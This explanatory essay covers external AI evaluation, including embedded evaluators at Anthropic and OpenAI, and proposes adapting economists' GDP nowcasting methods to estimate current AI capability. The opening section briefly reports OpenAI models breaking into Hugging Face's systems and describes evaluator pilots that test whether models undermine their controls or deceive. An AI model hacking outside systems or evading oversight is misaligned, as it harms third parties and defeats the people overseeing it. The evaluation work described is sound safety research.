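Since October 2026, developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Before that, an outside organisation typically received a nearly finished model for a short time before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of tests. Its assessment drew mainly on material from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

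Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this kind of access comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research believes tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on how well a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

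On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants outsiders to know as much about its systems as it does, but cannot publish everything itself. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the METR team's six members use company laptops, offices and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can require redactions in a few preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

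OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements involving METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

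OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

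Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay considerably. They can examine a checkpoint during training, and can learn about a new tool or a failed safeguard at about the same time as the staff. Wide access to internal data allowed METR's other publication of 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to describe the company's situation the month before, whereas METR's reviews of the August report described models from July.

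Readers had to take much of this assessment on trust, however, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Faster evidence that only a few people can see is more useful to a company making its own decisions than to a regulator who has to justify a rule in public.

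The OpenAI pilots also have end dates. Once Transluce's six weeks are over, its findings will start to go out of date, like those of any other test. Transluce's work and Apollo Research's project both examine how models behave and whether tests can detect that behavior. They do not directly update the evidence on whether a model can help someone build a weapon or attack a network.

### When testing is slower than progress

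The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the science written by experts from many countries, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The field was moving too fast for one report a year, so the team published two shorter Key Updates in between, in October and November 2025. Such updates work well for a summary, which takes weeks to write, but they don't make the studies it summarises any newer, and some of those studies take much longer.

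Biology has the clearest example. In a wet-lab trial, researchers compare how well people do real laboratory work with and without help from an AI model. This gives much better evidence than written questions, because someone can know the right answer and still fail in the lab, but it is slow. When Anthropic explained the 2026 rewrite of its policy, it cited an extensive wet-lab trial it had supported. The results were ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

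Anthropic's release dates show how quickly a trial can go out of date. A six-month trial that began on the day the company announced Mythos Preview would have produced results in October 2026, when Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 were already out and Mythos 5.2 was a month away. Testing more often would not help, because the second trial would also finish after newer models were out.

A supporter of retesting can reply that developers can run quick, automated tests on every new version and save the slow tests for versions whose scores raise concern. OpenAI's 2025 framework does this with automated "scalable" evaluations, which have a score that signals a possible problem, and "deep dives", which can include human experts or laboratory studies. The EU Code similarly provides for lighter tests at points during a model's development and a full assessment before release.

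This depends on the quick test being able to tell dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose that a share q of models would give real help in making a weapon, that the quick test flags all of these, and that it also flags a share f of the harmless models. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is then

P = q / (q + f(1 − q))

If 10% of models are dangerous and the quick test flags 10% of harmless models, a flagged model has a 53% chance of being dangerous, so the slow test is well worth running. If the quick test flags 90% of harmless models, the chance is 11%, barely above the 10% the developer started with.

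Anthropic is close to the second situation. Its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer use those tests to make a strong case that the risk is low. But it does not consider passing them strong evidence that the risk is high. Nearly every new model would trigger the slow trial, and the quick tests would give little help in deciding which model to study first. Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research are also saturated. Repeating a saturated test gives a more recent result but almost no new information, so the developer has to spend time building a harder one.

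Quick tests can also miss a danger altogether. Written questions measure what a model knows, but much of the help that matters in a laboratory may come from spotting a beginner's mistakes. A model could get better at this without any change in its score. Poor elicitation can also hide a danger by keeping the score too low to trigger the slow test.

Late results from a slow trial can confirm that protections are needed, but they are weak evidence for removing them. If an older model gave beginners substantial help, the developer can reasonably assume that a stronger successor with the same safeguards would help them at least as much. But the successor may help beginners even if the older model gave them no measurable help.

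Anthropic has responded to the uncertainty by adding the relevant safeguards to its own models without waiting for proof. It has had less success persuading governments and other companies to act. It acknowledged that its internal uncertainty made its case to them weak, and that it had hoped clearer test results would produce more agreement about the risks.

A developer can also hold a model back while testing continues. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next frontier model, with a further delay possible in January. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it will try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model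 to train later ones.

Six weeks is long enough for a full set of automated tests, which takes METR one to two weeks, but probably too short for a wet-lab trial. It is hard for one company to wait longer while its competitors keep releasing models. Amodei suggested that Congress could give a federal AI centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted, and he indicated that Anthropic would not pause alone while competitors overtook it.

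## How economists estimate the present from late and partial data

Central banks set interest rates based on the state of the economy, but the broadest measure of it, gross domestic product (GDP), is published late. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter. The United States and the United Kingdom publish their first official estimates about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area takes two or three weeks longer, according to *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Banbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2012). When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets in the middle of March, its newest GDP figure covers the last three months of the previous year.

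Statisticians then revise the figure as fuller data come in. The first estimate of US growth differs from the latest one by an average of 1.1 percentage points, according to *Hey, Economist! How Do You Forecast the Present?* (Snider, 2017), an interview with economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed). That is large for an economy that normally grows by 2 or 3% a year. US quarterly growth figures are annualised, meaning they show how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

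Other data come out sooner. Banbura and colleagues list the delays for US releases in January 2011:

| Indicator | Days between the end of the period and publication |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Fed business survey | 10 days before the month ends |
| Survey of manufacturers' purchasing managers | 3 |
| Employment and unemployment | 7 |
| Industrial production | 14 |
| GDP | 28 |
| Imports and exports | 43 |

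The earliest releases are surveys in which businesses report how things are going. Counts of what firms made or sold take longer. In nowcasting, economists combine both kinds of data into an estimate of GDP growth and update it with each new release.

Central banks used to estimate the current state of the economy with judgement and "bridge equations", which relate quarterly GDP to one or a few monthly indicators. If data for only one month of the quarter had been published, a separate equation forecast the other two. These equations are simple, but each uses only a little of the available data, and none shows how a surprise in one indicator should change expectations for the others.

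### A factor model, step by step

Using every indicator at once causes a different problem. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007), the paper that established the modern method, used about 200 monthly series but had only around 90 quarters of GDP growth to learn from. An ordinary regression cannot estimate 200 separate effects from 90 observations.

Their solution relies on the fact that economic indicators tend to rise and fall together. In a recession, factories cut output, shops sell less and employers stop hiring. A dynamic factor model assumes that a few hidden common factors cause most of these movements. The model has two equations. The first connects the hidden factors to the published data:

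x_t = Λf_t + e_t

Here x_t is the list of indicators for month t, each adjusted to have an average of zero, and f_t is the list of factors. Λ is a table of numbers, called loadings, that measure how strongly each indicator responds to each factor. e_t covers influences specific to one indicator, such as a strike that affects car production but little else.

The second equation describes how the factors change over time:

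f_t = Af_{t−1} + u_t

A determines how much of last month's state carries over into this month, and u_t is a new shock to the whole economy. If there is one factor and A is 0.8, an economy one unit above normal last month will be 0.8 units above normal this month, unless there is a new shock.

Nobody observes the factors, so economists have to estimate them together with Λ and A. Giannone and colleagues did this in stages:

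1. They cut the data off at the last month for which every series had a value, which left a complete table.
2. They used principal components, a standard technique for finding the combinations of series that account for most of their shared movement, to make a first estimate of the factors. They kept two.
3. They estimated Λ, A and the sizes of the shocks by regression on those factors.
4. They went back to the full data, including the incomplete recent months, and re-estimated the factors with a Kalman smoother, which is described below.
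5. They regressed past GDP growth on the factors and used the result to turn the current factors into a nowcast.

Two factors therefore take the place of 200 indicators in the final regression, and 90 quarters are enough to estimate their effects.

### How the Kalman filter updates the estimate

The Kalman filter is a procedure for tracking something hidden through a series of imperfect measurements. (The smoother used by Giannone and colleagues also goes back and improves the estimates for earlier months.) With one factor and one indicator, each update has four steps:

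1. Multiply last month's estimate of the factor by A to get a prediction, f⁻. The variance of this prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is P⁻ = A²P + Q, where P is the variance of last month's estimate and Q is the variance of the shock u.
2. Use the prediction to forecast the indicator, as λf⁻, where λ is the indicator's loading. When the real figure x comes out, calculate the surprise, x − λf⁻.
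3. Calculate a weight, K = λP⁻/(λ²P⁻ + R), where R is the variance of e, the indicator's own noise.
4. Add K times the surprise to the prediction. The variance falls to (1 − Kλ)P⁻.

The weight is large when the prediction was uncertain and the indicator is reliable. A noisy indicator has a large R, so it moves the estimate very little.

For example, suppose A is 0.8, Q is 0.24, and last month's estimate was −0.5 with a variance of 0.25. The prediction for this month is then −0.4, with a variance of 0.4. If GDP growth is 2 + 1.5f per cent, the nowcast starts at 1.4 per cent.

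A business survey then comes out. Its loading is 1 and its noise variance is 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.4. The model's forecast was −0.4 and the result is 0.6, a surprise of 1. This raises the estimate of the factor from −0.4 to 0 and the nowcast to 2.0%. The variance of the factor estimate falls to 0.24.

Two weeks later the government publishes industrial production, which has the same loading as the survey but is more reliable, with a noise variance of only 0.24. The model's forecast is now 0, and the published figure is −0.2. The difference gets a weight of 0.5, so the factor falls to −0.1 and the nowcast to 1.85%. The weight would have been 0.63 if industrial production had come out before the survey, because the nowcast would not yet have included the information the two indicators share.

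Giannone and colleagues found the same pattern in US data. The group of releases that improved their nowcast most included the early Philadelphia survey, while industrial production contributed almost nothing because it came out later. In an extreme case they describe, where two sets of data move together perfectly, the set released first contributes all the information.

### The ragged edge

Because delays differ, the most recent rows of the data table always have gaps. Given the delays listed above, an economist on 20 February would have the Philadelphia survey for February, employment and industrial production for January, and trade figures for December. The newest GDP figure would be for the quarter that ended in December. Economists call this uneven boundary the ragged edge, or jagged edge.

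Cutting the table back to the last complete month would throw away the newest and most useful data. To avoid this, Giannone and colleagues had the Kalman filter treat a missing value as a measurement with infinite noise. When R is infinite, the weight K is zero, so the missing value has no effect and the estimate stays at the prediction from the second equation until a real figure arrives.

The same device handles data of different frequencies. A monthly model can treat GDP as a monthly series that is missing two months out of three. Banbura and colleagues show that a quarter's growth is then approximately a weighted sum of growth in five months:

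y_t + 2y_{t−1} + 3y_{t−2} + 2y_{t−3} + y_{t−4}

where t is the last month of the quarter. The last two terms belong to the previous quarter and carry a third of the total weight. This is because a quarter's output is compared with the average of the three months before it, so an economy that was already climbing at the end of December starts the new quarter ahead. Some of what determines a quarter's growth has therefore happened before the quarter begins.

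### Surprises and weights

With many indicators, the change in the nowcast after a set of releases is the sum of each surprise multiplied by its weight:

new nowcast − old nowcast = Σ w_j (x_j − x̂_j)

where x_j is the published figure, x̂_j is the model's forecast of it, and w_j combines the Kalman weight with the effect of the factors on GDP. In the invented example, the survey's weight was 1.5 × 0.4, or 0.6 percentage points of GDP growth for each unit of surprise. Bad news that the model had fully anticipated does not change the nowcast.

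This lets forecasters explain each change, which is a large part of the method's appeal to policymakers. *Macroeconomic Nowcasting and Forecasting with Big Data* (Bok, Caratelli and colleagues, 2018) sets out the methodology of the New York Fed Staff Nowcast, which the bank began publishing in April 2016. The bank releases a new estimate every Friday with a breakdown by type of data. On 7 July 2023, for example, the nowcast fell by 0.6 percentage points, which the bank attributed on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics, to disappointing manufacturing surveys and trade figures.

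A nowcast also moves when statistical agencies revise old data and when economists re-estimate the model, neither of which the formula includes. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) attributes 6% of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019, and 19% in the more turbulent period of 2021–2022, to changes in the model's parameters and its treatment of outliers.

Adding more data can do little to improve a nowcast. Banbura and colleagues used 24 headline series and cite evidence that detailed breakdowns of them barely improve accuracy. They also added daily share prices, interest rates and oil prices, and reran the model for the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Daily data accounted for only 8% of the reduction in the model's uncertainty over that period, even though markets were in turmoil. The New York Fed leaves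 financial prices out of its model.

### Testing a method on the data of the time

Researchers can easily make a nowcasting method look better than it is by testing it on today's database. That database includes figures that had not been published when the nowcast would have been made, and others that agencies have since corrected.

To prevent this, researchers need data vintages, which are the data as they stood on particular dates. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, assembled quarterly vintages of the main US series at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and showed that revisions can change forecasts. Croushore and Stark (2003) then used these vintages to check whether the findings of important published papers held up when the vintage changed. A researcher can now test what a method would have predicted in May 1995, for example, using only the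 data available that month.

Giannone and colleagues did not have vintages, the data as they stood at each past date, for all their series. They instead ran a "pseudo real-time" test, using data collected in March 2005 to test nowcasts for 1995 to 2004. This reproduced the order of the releases but not their later revisions. They had some reason to think this would do little harm, since revisions to 200 series should largely cancel out unless they are strongly correlated. Banbura and colleagues later used true vintages for 1995 to 2010 and reached broadly the same conclusions, so using revised data seems to have been acceptable in this case.

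This mistake is still common. The US government publishes consumer prices about ten days after the month ends, but databases label the figure with the month it describes. Guan and Chen (2026) point out in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* that a simulated investment decision at the end of March can therefore accidentally use March inflation before it is published. They replaced the figure with the nowcast the Cleveland Fed had published that day.

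### News and noise

Researchers also have to choose which version of GDP to judge a nowcast against. The choice depends on why the official figures change. In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished revisions that add news from those that remove noise.

A revision adds news if the first estimate made the best use of the information available and the agency later learned something more:

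final = first + n

where n is unrelated to the first estimate. Nobody could have predicted the revision, and the final figures vary more than the first ones. A revision removes noise if the first estimate was the true value plus a measurement error:

first = final + m

where m is unrelated to the final figure. The first estimates then vary more than the final ones, and a careful reader can partly predict the revision, because an unusually high first estimate probably includes a positive error.

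Suppose true growth averages 2% with a variance of 4, and the error in the first estimate has a variance of 1. The best guess at the final figure keeps 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the first estimate's distance from the average. A first estimate of 5% implies a final figure of about 4.4%. If the revisions were pure news, the best guess would stay at 5%.

Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that revisions to US output were mostly "news", meaning information that was not available when the first estimate was made. If so, economists cannot improve on the first official estimate just by adjusting it towards the average. Even a perfect forecast of that estimate will leave out what the agency learns later.

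The last quarter of 2008 shows how much a nowcast's measured accuracy can depend on which version of the GDP figures it is compared with. The New York Fed's *Central Banking Seminar Presentation* (2019) reconstructs what the bank's original model would have estimated. The reconstructed nowcast turned negative in mid-October, about six weeks before the committee that dates US recessions announced that one had begun. It ended at −3.6%, close to the first official estimate of −3.8% but more than 4 points from later revisions, which put the fall at more than 8%.

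### What late data do to policy advice

Revisions can also change what policymakers ought to have done. A standard guide to interest rates is the Taylor rule:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5g

where i is the recommended interest rate, π is inflation and g is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy is producing above or below its sustainable capacity. If statisticians revise inflation up by 1 point, the recommended rate rises by 1.5 points. If they revise the output gap by 2 points, it changes by 1 point.

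*Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 1998) examined how much this had mattered in practice. Orphanides, working at the Federal Reserve, built a database of the estimates and forecasts available in each quarter and used it to reconstruct what the rule would have recommended at the time. Those recommendations differed considerably from the ones based on revised data. The recommendation for a given quarter also kept changing, with substantial revisions even a year later.

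This affects how economists judge past decisions. The published version, *Monetary policy rules based on real-time data* (2001), concludes that studies using revised data give a misleading picture of how the Federal Reserve behaved. An official who followed the rule might appear to have broken it because the figures have since changed. Orphanides (2002) applied this reasoning to the 1970s, when US inflation was high, and argued that that decade's decisions could be consistent with a modern, systematic and forward-looking policy. Even a good rule can produce poor results from wrong inputs. For example, if officials believed that output was 4% below capacity when it was at capacity, the Taylor rule would recommend an interest rate 2 percentage points too low.

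A nowcast of GDP can reduce the delay in measuring output, but nobody observes capacity directly, and estimates of it may change for years.

### The record before the pandemic

In normal times, nowcasts have been about as good as expert forecasts, and useful for only a short period ahead. Giannone and colleagues compared their model with a naive forecast that growth would equal its long-run average. The model did worse than the naive forecast during the first month of a quarter. It did better from early in the second month, when the employment report brought the first hard data on the quarter, and kept improving after that. For quarters after the current one, neither the model nor the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US poll of economists, did better than the naive forecast.

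Banbura and colleagues found that their model performed about as well as the professional forecasters in the middle of the quarter, and better than bridge equations. This is a respectable result for an automated procedure, since experts can use anything they read or hear.

The New York Fed has published the most detailed figures on the accuracy of its own estimates. Almuzara and colleagues calculated what the 2023 version of the bank's model would have estimated in each quarter since 2006, using the data as published at the time. The table gives the root mean squared error of these estimates against the first official estimate. This measures the typical miss, with large misses counted more heavily.

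| When the nowcast was made | 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 2020 Q4 to 2023 Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before the first estimate | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| One month before | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| The day before | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

Before the pandemic, the nowcast became more accurate as data accumulated. The final nowcast's typical miss was 1.1 points against the first official estimate and 1.4 against the third, which is published about two months later. The New York Fed found that its original model's final nowcasts predicted the latest GDP figures about as well as the first official estimates did.

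An average can hide big differences between quarters. For the last quarter of 2016, the nowcast was 2.1%, and the official figure was first 1.9% and later revised to 2.1%. For the next quarter, the nowcast was 2.7%, but the first official estimate was 0.7%. Andrea Tambalotti, one of the model's developers, told Snider that the aim was to measure underlying economic activity rather than predict any single GDP figure. This aim is reasonable, but it makes failure harder to identify because nobody publishes a figure for underlying activity.

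### What happened in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020 the US economy changed faster than at any time in the data economists had used to build their models. The extreme figures made the New York Fed's nowcasting model so hard to estimate that the bank suspended its nowcast from September 2021 until September 2023.

The new version allows the size of shocks to change over time, treats some extreme figures as outliers, and adds a separate "COVID" factor for March to September 2020 only. Almuzara and colleagues used it to reconstruct the nowcast for the second quarter of 2020. The nowcast was 1.4% before the bank's scheduled re-estimation at the start of April and had fallen to −16.4% two weeks after it, following very weak manufacturing surveys. When the April employment figures came out in early May, it fell to −143.1%.

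That number is impossible because output cannot fall below zero, so annualised growth cannot be lower than −100%. But the model's equations are linear and have no such limit. A job loss far outside past experience produced a huge surprise, and the model multiplied it by its usual kind of weight. Later data and adjustments for outliers brought the final nowcast to −36.6%, reasonably close to the first official estimate of −32.9%.

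The model's uncertainty range was a more serious failure because it was too narrow. By the end of the quarter, the range meant to contain the true figure 68% of the time was only 2.8 points wide and did not include both the nowcast and the official estimate. In the third quarter, the range was 2.7 points wide, but the nowcast of 24.9% was more than 8 points below the official 33.1%.

Even these results benefit from hindsight. In the reconstruction, the COVID factor starts at the beginning of April 2020, but the bank's economists designed it afterwards, when they knew which months had been abnormal. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques are more recent than the period and call the results "historical reconstructions". Even when a test uses only the data available at the time, researchers can still choose a model that suits events they already know about.

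Accuracy remained poor after the worst was over. For the first quarter of 2022, the reconstructed nowcast was 4.1%, and the first official estimate was −1.4%. That quarter accounts for about two-fifths of the total squared error between late 2020 and early 2023, but the typical miss in the other nine quarters was still 2.3 points. Guessing 2.5% every quarter would have produced a typical miss of 2.9 points over the whole period, compared with 2.8 for the model. The model's 35 data series therefore gave it hardly any advantage over a constant guess, though ten quarters are too few to establish how good the model is.

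### A real-time test in 2026

The safest way to test nowcasts is to record them before the official figures exist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* for 16 US indicators released between December 2025 and May 2026, to see whether language models with web search could nowcast as well as economists. Past data would not have provided a fair test, because the models had probably memorised the published figures during training.

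Four models produced a new estimate of each indicator every hour until its release. Zhao and colleagues compared these estimates with the median forecast of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, with a simple statistical model and, for three indicators, with nowcasts from regional Federal Reserve banks. Their main score gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. A score of zero means a forecaster did as well as the Bloomberg median. The best model, GPT-5, scored +0.004, effectively a tie. The other three scored somewhat below zero.

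The language models did better than the Bloomberg economists on production and housing, and worse on consumer spending and inflation. Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets on prediction markets. On GDP, the New York Fed's nowcast earned more than any of the four language models, but three of them beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, GDPNow. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg economists beat all four.

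These rankings are fragile. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP in one period, but they all depended on the same official figure, so they amount to far fewer than 1,423 independent tests. The returns depend on market prices as well as accuracy. All four models dated from 2025, so the results may understate what newer ones can do.

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave the task to a team of agents in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the research and another checked it independently. The team scored +0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080. Much of the difference came from the team staying closer to the economists' median. The single agent's estimates differed from that median by 0.97 units on average, although the official figures differed from it by only 0.62, and it got the direction right 38% of the time. The team's estimates differed from the median by 0.26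 units, and it got the direction right 54% of the time.

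## What a nowcast of AI capability would look like

A nowcast would replace a months-old evaluation with an explicit estimate of what AI can do now, along with a range of uncertainty. Analysts would update both whenever new evidence came in.

The main argument for nowcasting is that officials can't wait for full tests before making decisions, while evidence that is easier to gather arrives every week. Most people would trust a careful evaluation more than a public benchmark, but a six-month-old evaluation and a new benchmark result both contain some information, and a nowcast provides a rule for how much weight to give each. The result is a probability, such as a 20% chance that the frontier has passed a danger threshold, which officials can weigh against the harm of acting too early.

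Nowcasting could also make laboratory trials more useful, even when newer models come out before the trials finish. If the model in a trial has also taken some quick tests, researchers can learn how much a model with those scores actually helps people. They can then use newer models' scores to estimate how much those models would help, as long as the quick tests are still hard enough to tell models apart.

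A nowcast could help a developer decide how wide a safety margin should be and when to run the next full test, but the developer would still need both. The developer would use the results of each full test to correct the nowcast.

### The parts of the estimate

In the economists' terms, the hidden state would be a specific capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. Analysts would have to choose whether to estimate it for the frontier or for one model.

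If x is the capability now, a simple version of the economists' model has three equations:

x_now = x_then + drift + shock

full test = x + small error

quick indicator = a + λx + larger error

Researchers would estimate a and λ from models that had taken both the full test and the quick one. The main candidates for the evidence are:

| Series | How soon it arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
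| Laboratory trials with human participants | Many months | Newer models are out by the end |
| Full agent evaluations, such as METR's time horizons | One to two weeks of testing at least, often much longer to publication | Costly, so many models go untested |
| Quick automated suites | Can run on every new version | Strong models soon pass nearly everything |
| Public benchmarks | Often around a model's release | Mostly measure general ability, not danger |
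| Usage data | Monthly or faster | Companies hold most of it |
| Incident data | Monthly or faster | Depends on who is looking and what they report |

The slow series can take a long time to become public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, brought together two years of testing. AISI knew the results as they came in, but the public could not have used them in a nowcast before the report came out.

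Data that arrives quickly can be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported on 8 July that 21 organisations had disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. This is good evidence that AI had become better at finding flaws, and it was available within days. But Anthropic's partners were using the model to find and fix bugs, so the count also depends on how many defenders had access and how hard they were looking. A fall next year might only mean that they had already fixed the bugs that were easy to find.

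Usage data have a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The share can't go above 100%, so it will reveal little about further progress.

### Epoch AI's capability index

The nearest existing tool is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

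score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b is high if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and low if they vary a lot. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

This equation lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose models A and B take an easy benchmark and score 27% and 73%. If the slope is 1, A's ability is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and B's is 1 unit above, so B is 2 units ahead of A. Models B and C then take a hard benchmark and score 12% and 50%, which puts C 2 units ahead of B. C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, and the hard benchmark is 3 units harder than the easy one.

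Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because these had too little overlap with the rest.

The data determine only the differences between models, so someone has to choose where the scale starts and how large a unit is. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index uses a more readable scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

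The same equation shows why saturated tests are of little use. For small changes in ability, the score of a model at p rises by α × p × (1 − p) per unit of ability. This rate is 0.25α at a score of 50% but only 0.02α at 98%, so an error of one percentage point in the score causes an error in the estimated ability about 13 times as large at 98% as at 50%.

To estimate the uncertainty in its trend, Epoch AI recalculates the index on 500 random resamples of the data. Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model in the data of 1 September 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. That range spans about five and a half months of progress at the current rate.

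Epoch AI calculated that rate from the models that had the highest score at release. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the top score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the trend held, the next model to take the lead would score about 168.8 on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 165.2 to 175.0.

The estimated rate depends on how researchers fit the trend line. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 90%, less than the increase from 6 to 14 implies. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but several different curves fitted each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. A nowcast needs a growth rate for its drift term, so it would have to include this uncertainty.

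Ho and colleagues also linked their ability scores to METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (an R² of 0.85), and the fitted relationship was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, would have a predicted horizon of about 3 hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured. The relationship between ability and horizon is close enough to be useful for a nowcast, because it lets easily obtained benchmark scores give a rough estimate of horizons, which take weeks to measure.

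Another approach also uses training computation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws in 2024. Their method summarises many models' public scores as a few underlying abilities, relates these to the computation used in training, and uses the fitted curves to predict performance on harder tasks. Ho and colleagues left computation out of their model, which makes it easier to keep up to date because developers often keep the amount they used secret.

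### What the index lacks as a nowcast

The index has no equation for change over time because Ho and colleagues wanted to measure the trend without assuming one. Epoch AI adds the trend line afterwards. If no new scores arrive for two months, the index stays the same, whereas a nowcast's estimate would rise and its range would widen.

It also measures general ability, but a model's strengths vary by subject. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's model an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. An official worried about cyberattacks would want a separate index for cybersecurity. Epoch AI has begun to make such comparisons. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best model with downloadable weights scores about the same on cybersecurity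 as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. That gap gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download a model with the cybersecurity skills of today's best closed models.

Even a cybersecurity index would need several more steps to become an estimate of risk. Nobody has connected the ECI to results from laboratory trials or attacks on defended networks, as Ho and colleagues connected it to time horizons. High scores also don't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

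Models that the public cannot use may be missing altogether. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not given Mythos Preview an official score in the months after Anthropic announced it. Outsiders estimated that the model was on the existing trend, but Anthropic's private version of the index placed it well above that trend.

The scores also come from tests with different set-ups. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, consistently, but takes other scores from outside sources, which generally use different scaffolds (the software around a model) for different models. Part of the gap between two models' scores may therefore come from their scaffolds.

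Finally, past scores change when Epoch AI adds data. In a table whose newest model dates from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the September 2026 table, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Both changes were well within the error ranges, but anyone testing a nowcast would have to know which figures were available at the time.

### Anthropic's threshold for the rate of progress

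One safety rule already depends on an up-to-date estimate of how fast AI is improving. Anthropic has a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which its models can reach in two ways. The first is that they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

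- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research caused much of the increase, and that continuing the trend would lead to even faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' normal progress in one. If better methods and more computing normally improve training by a factor of 9 each year, a doubled rate would improve it by 9 × 9, or 81. This requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on how much computing they have for experiments.

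Anthropic built the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index, to measure the rate of progress, and introduced it in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Among the models that advanced its own frontier, Anthropic fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate of progress had doubled.

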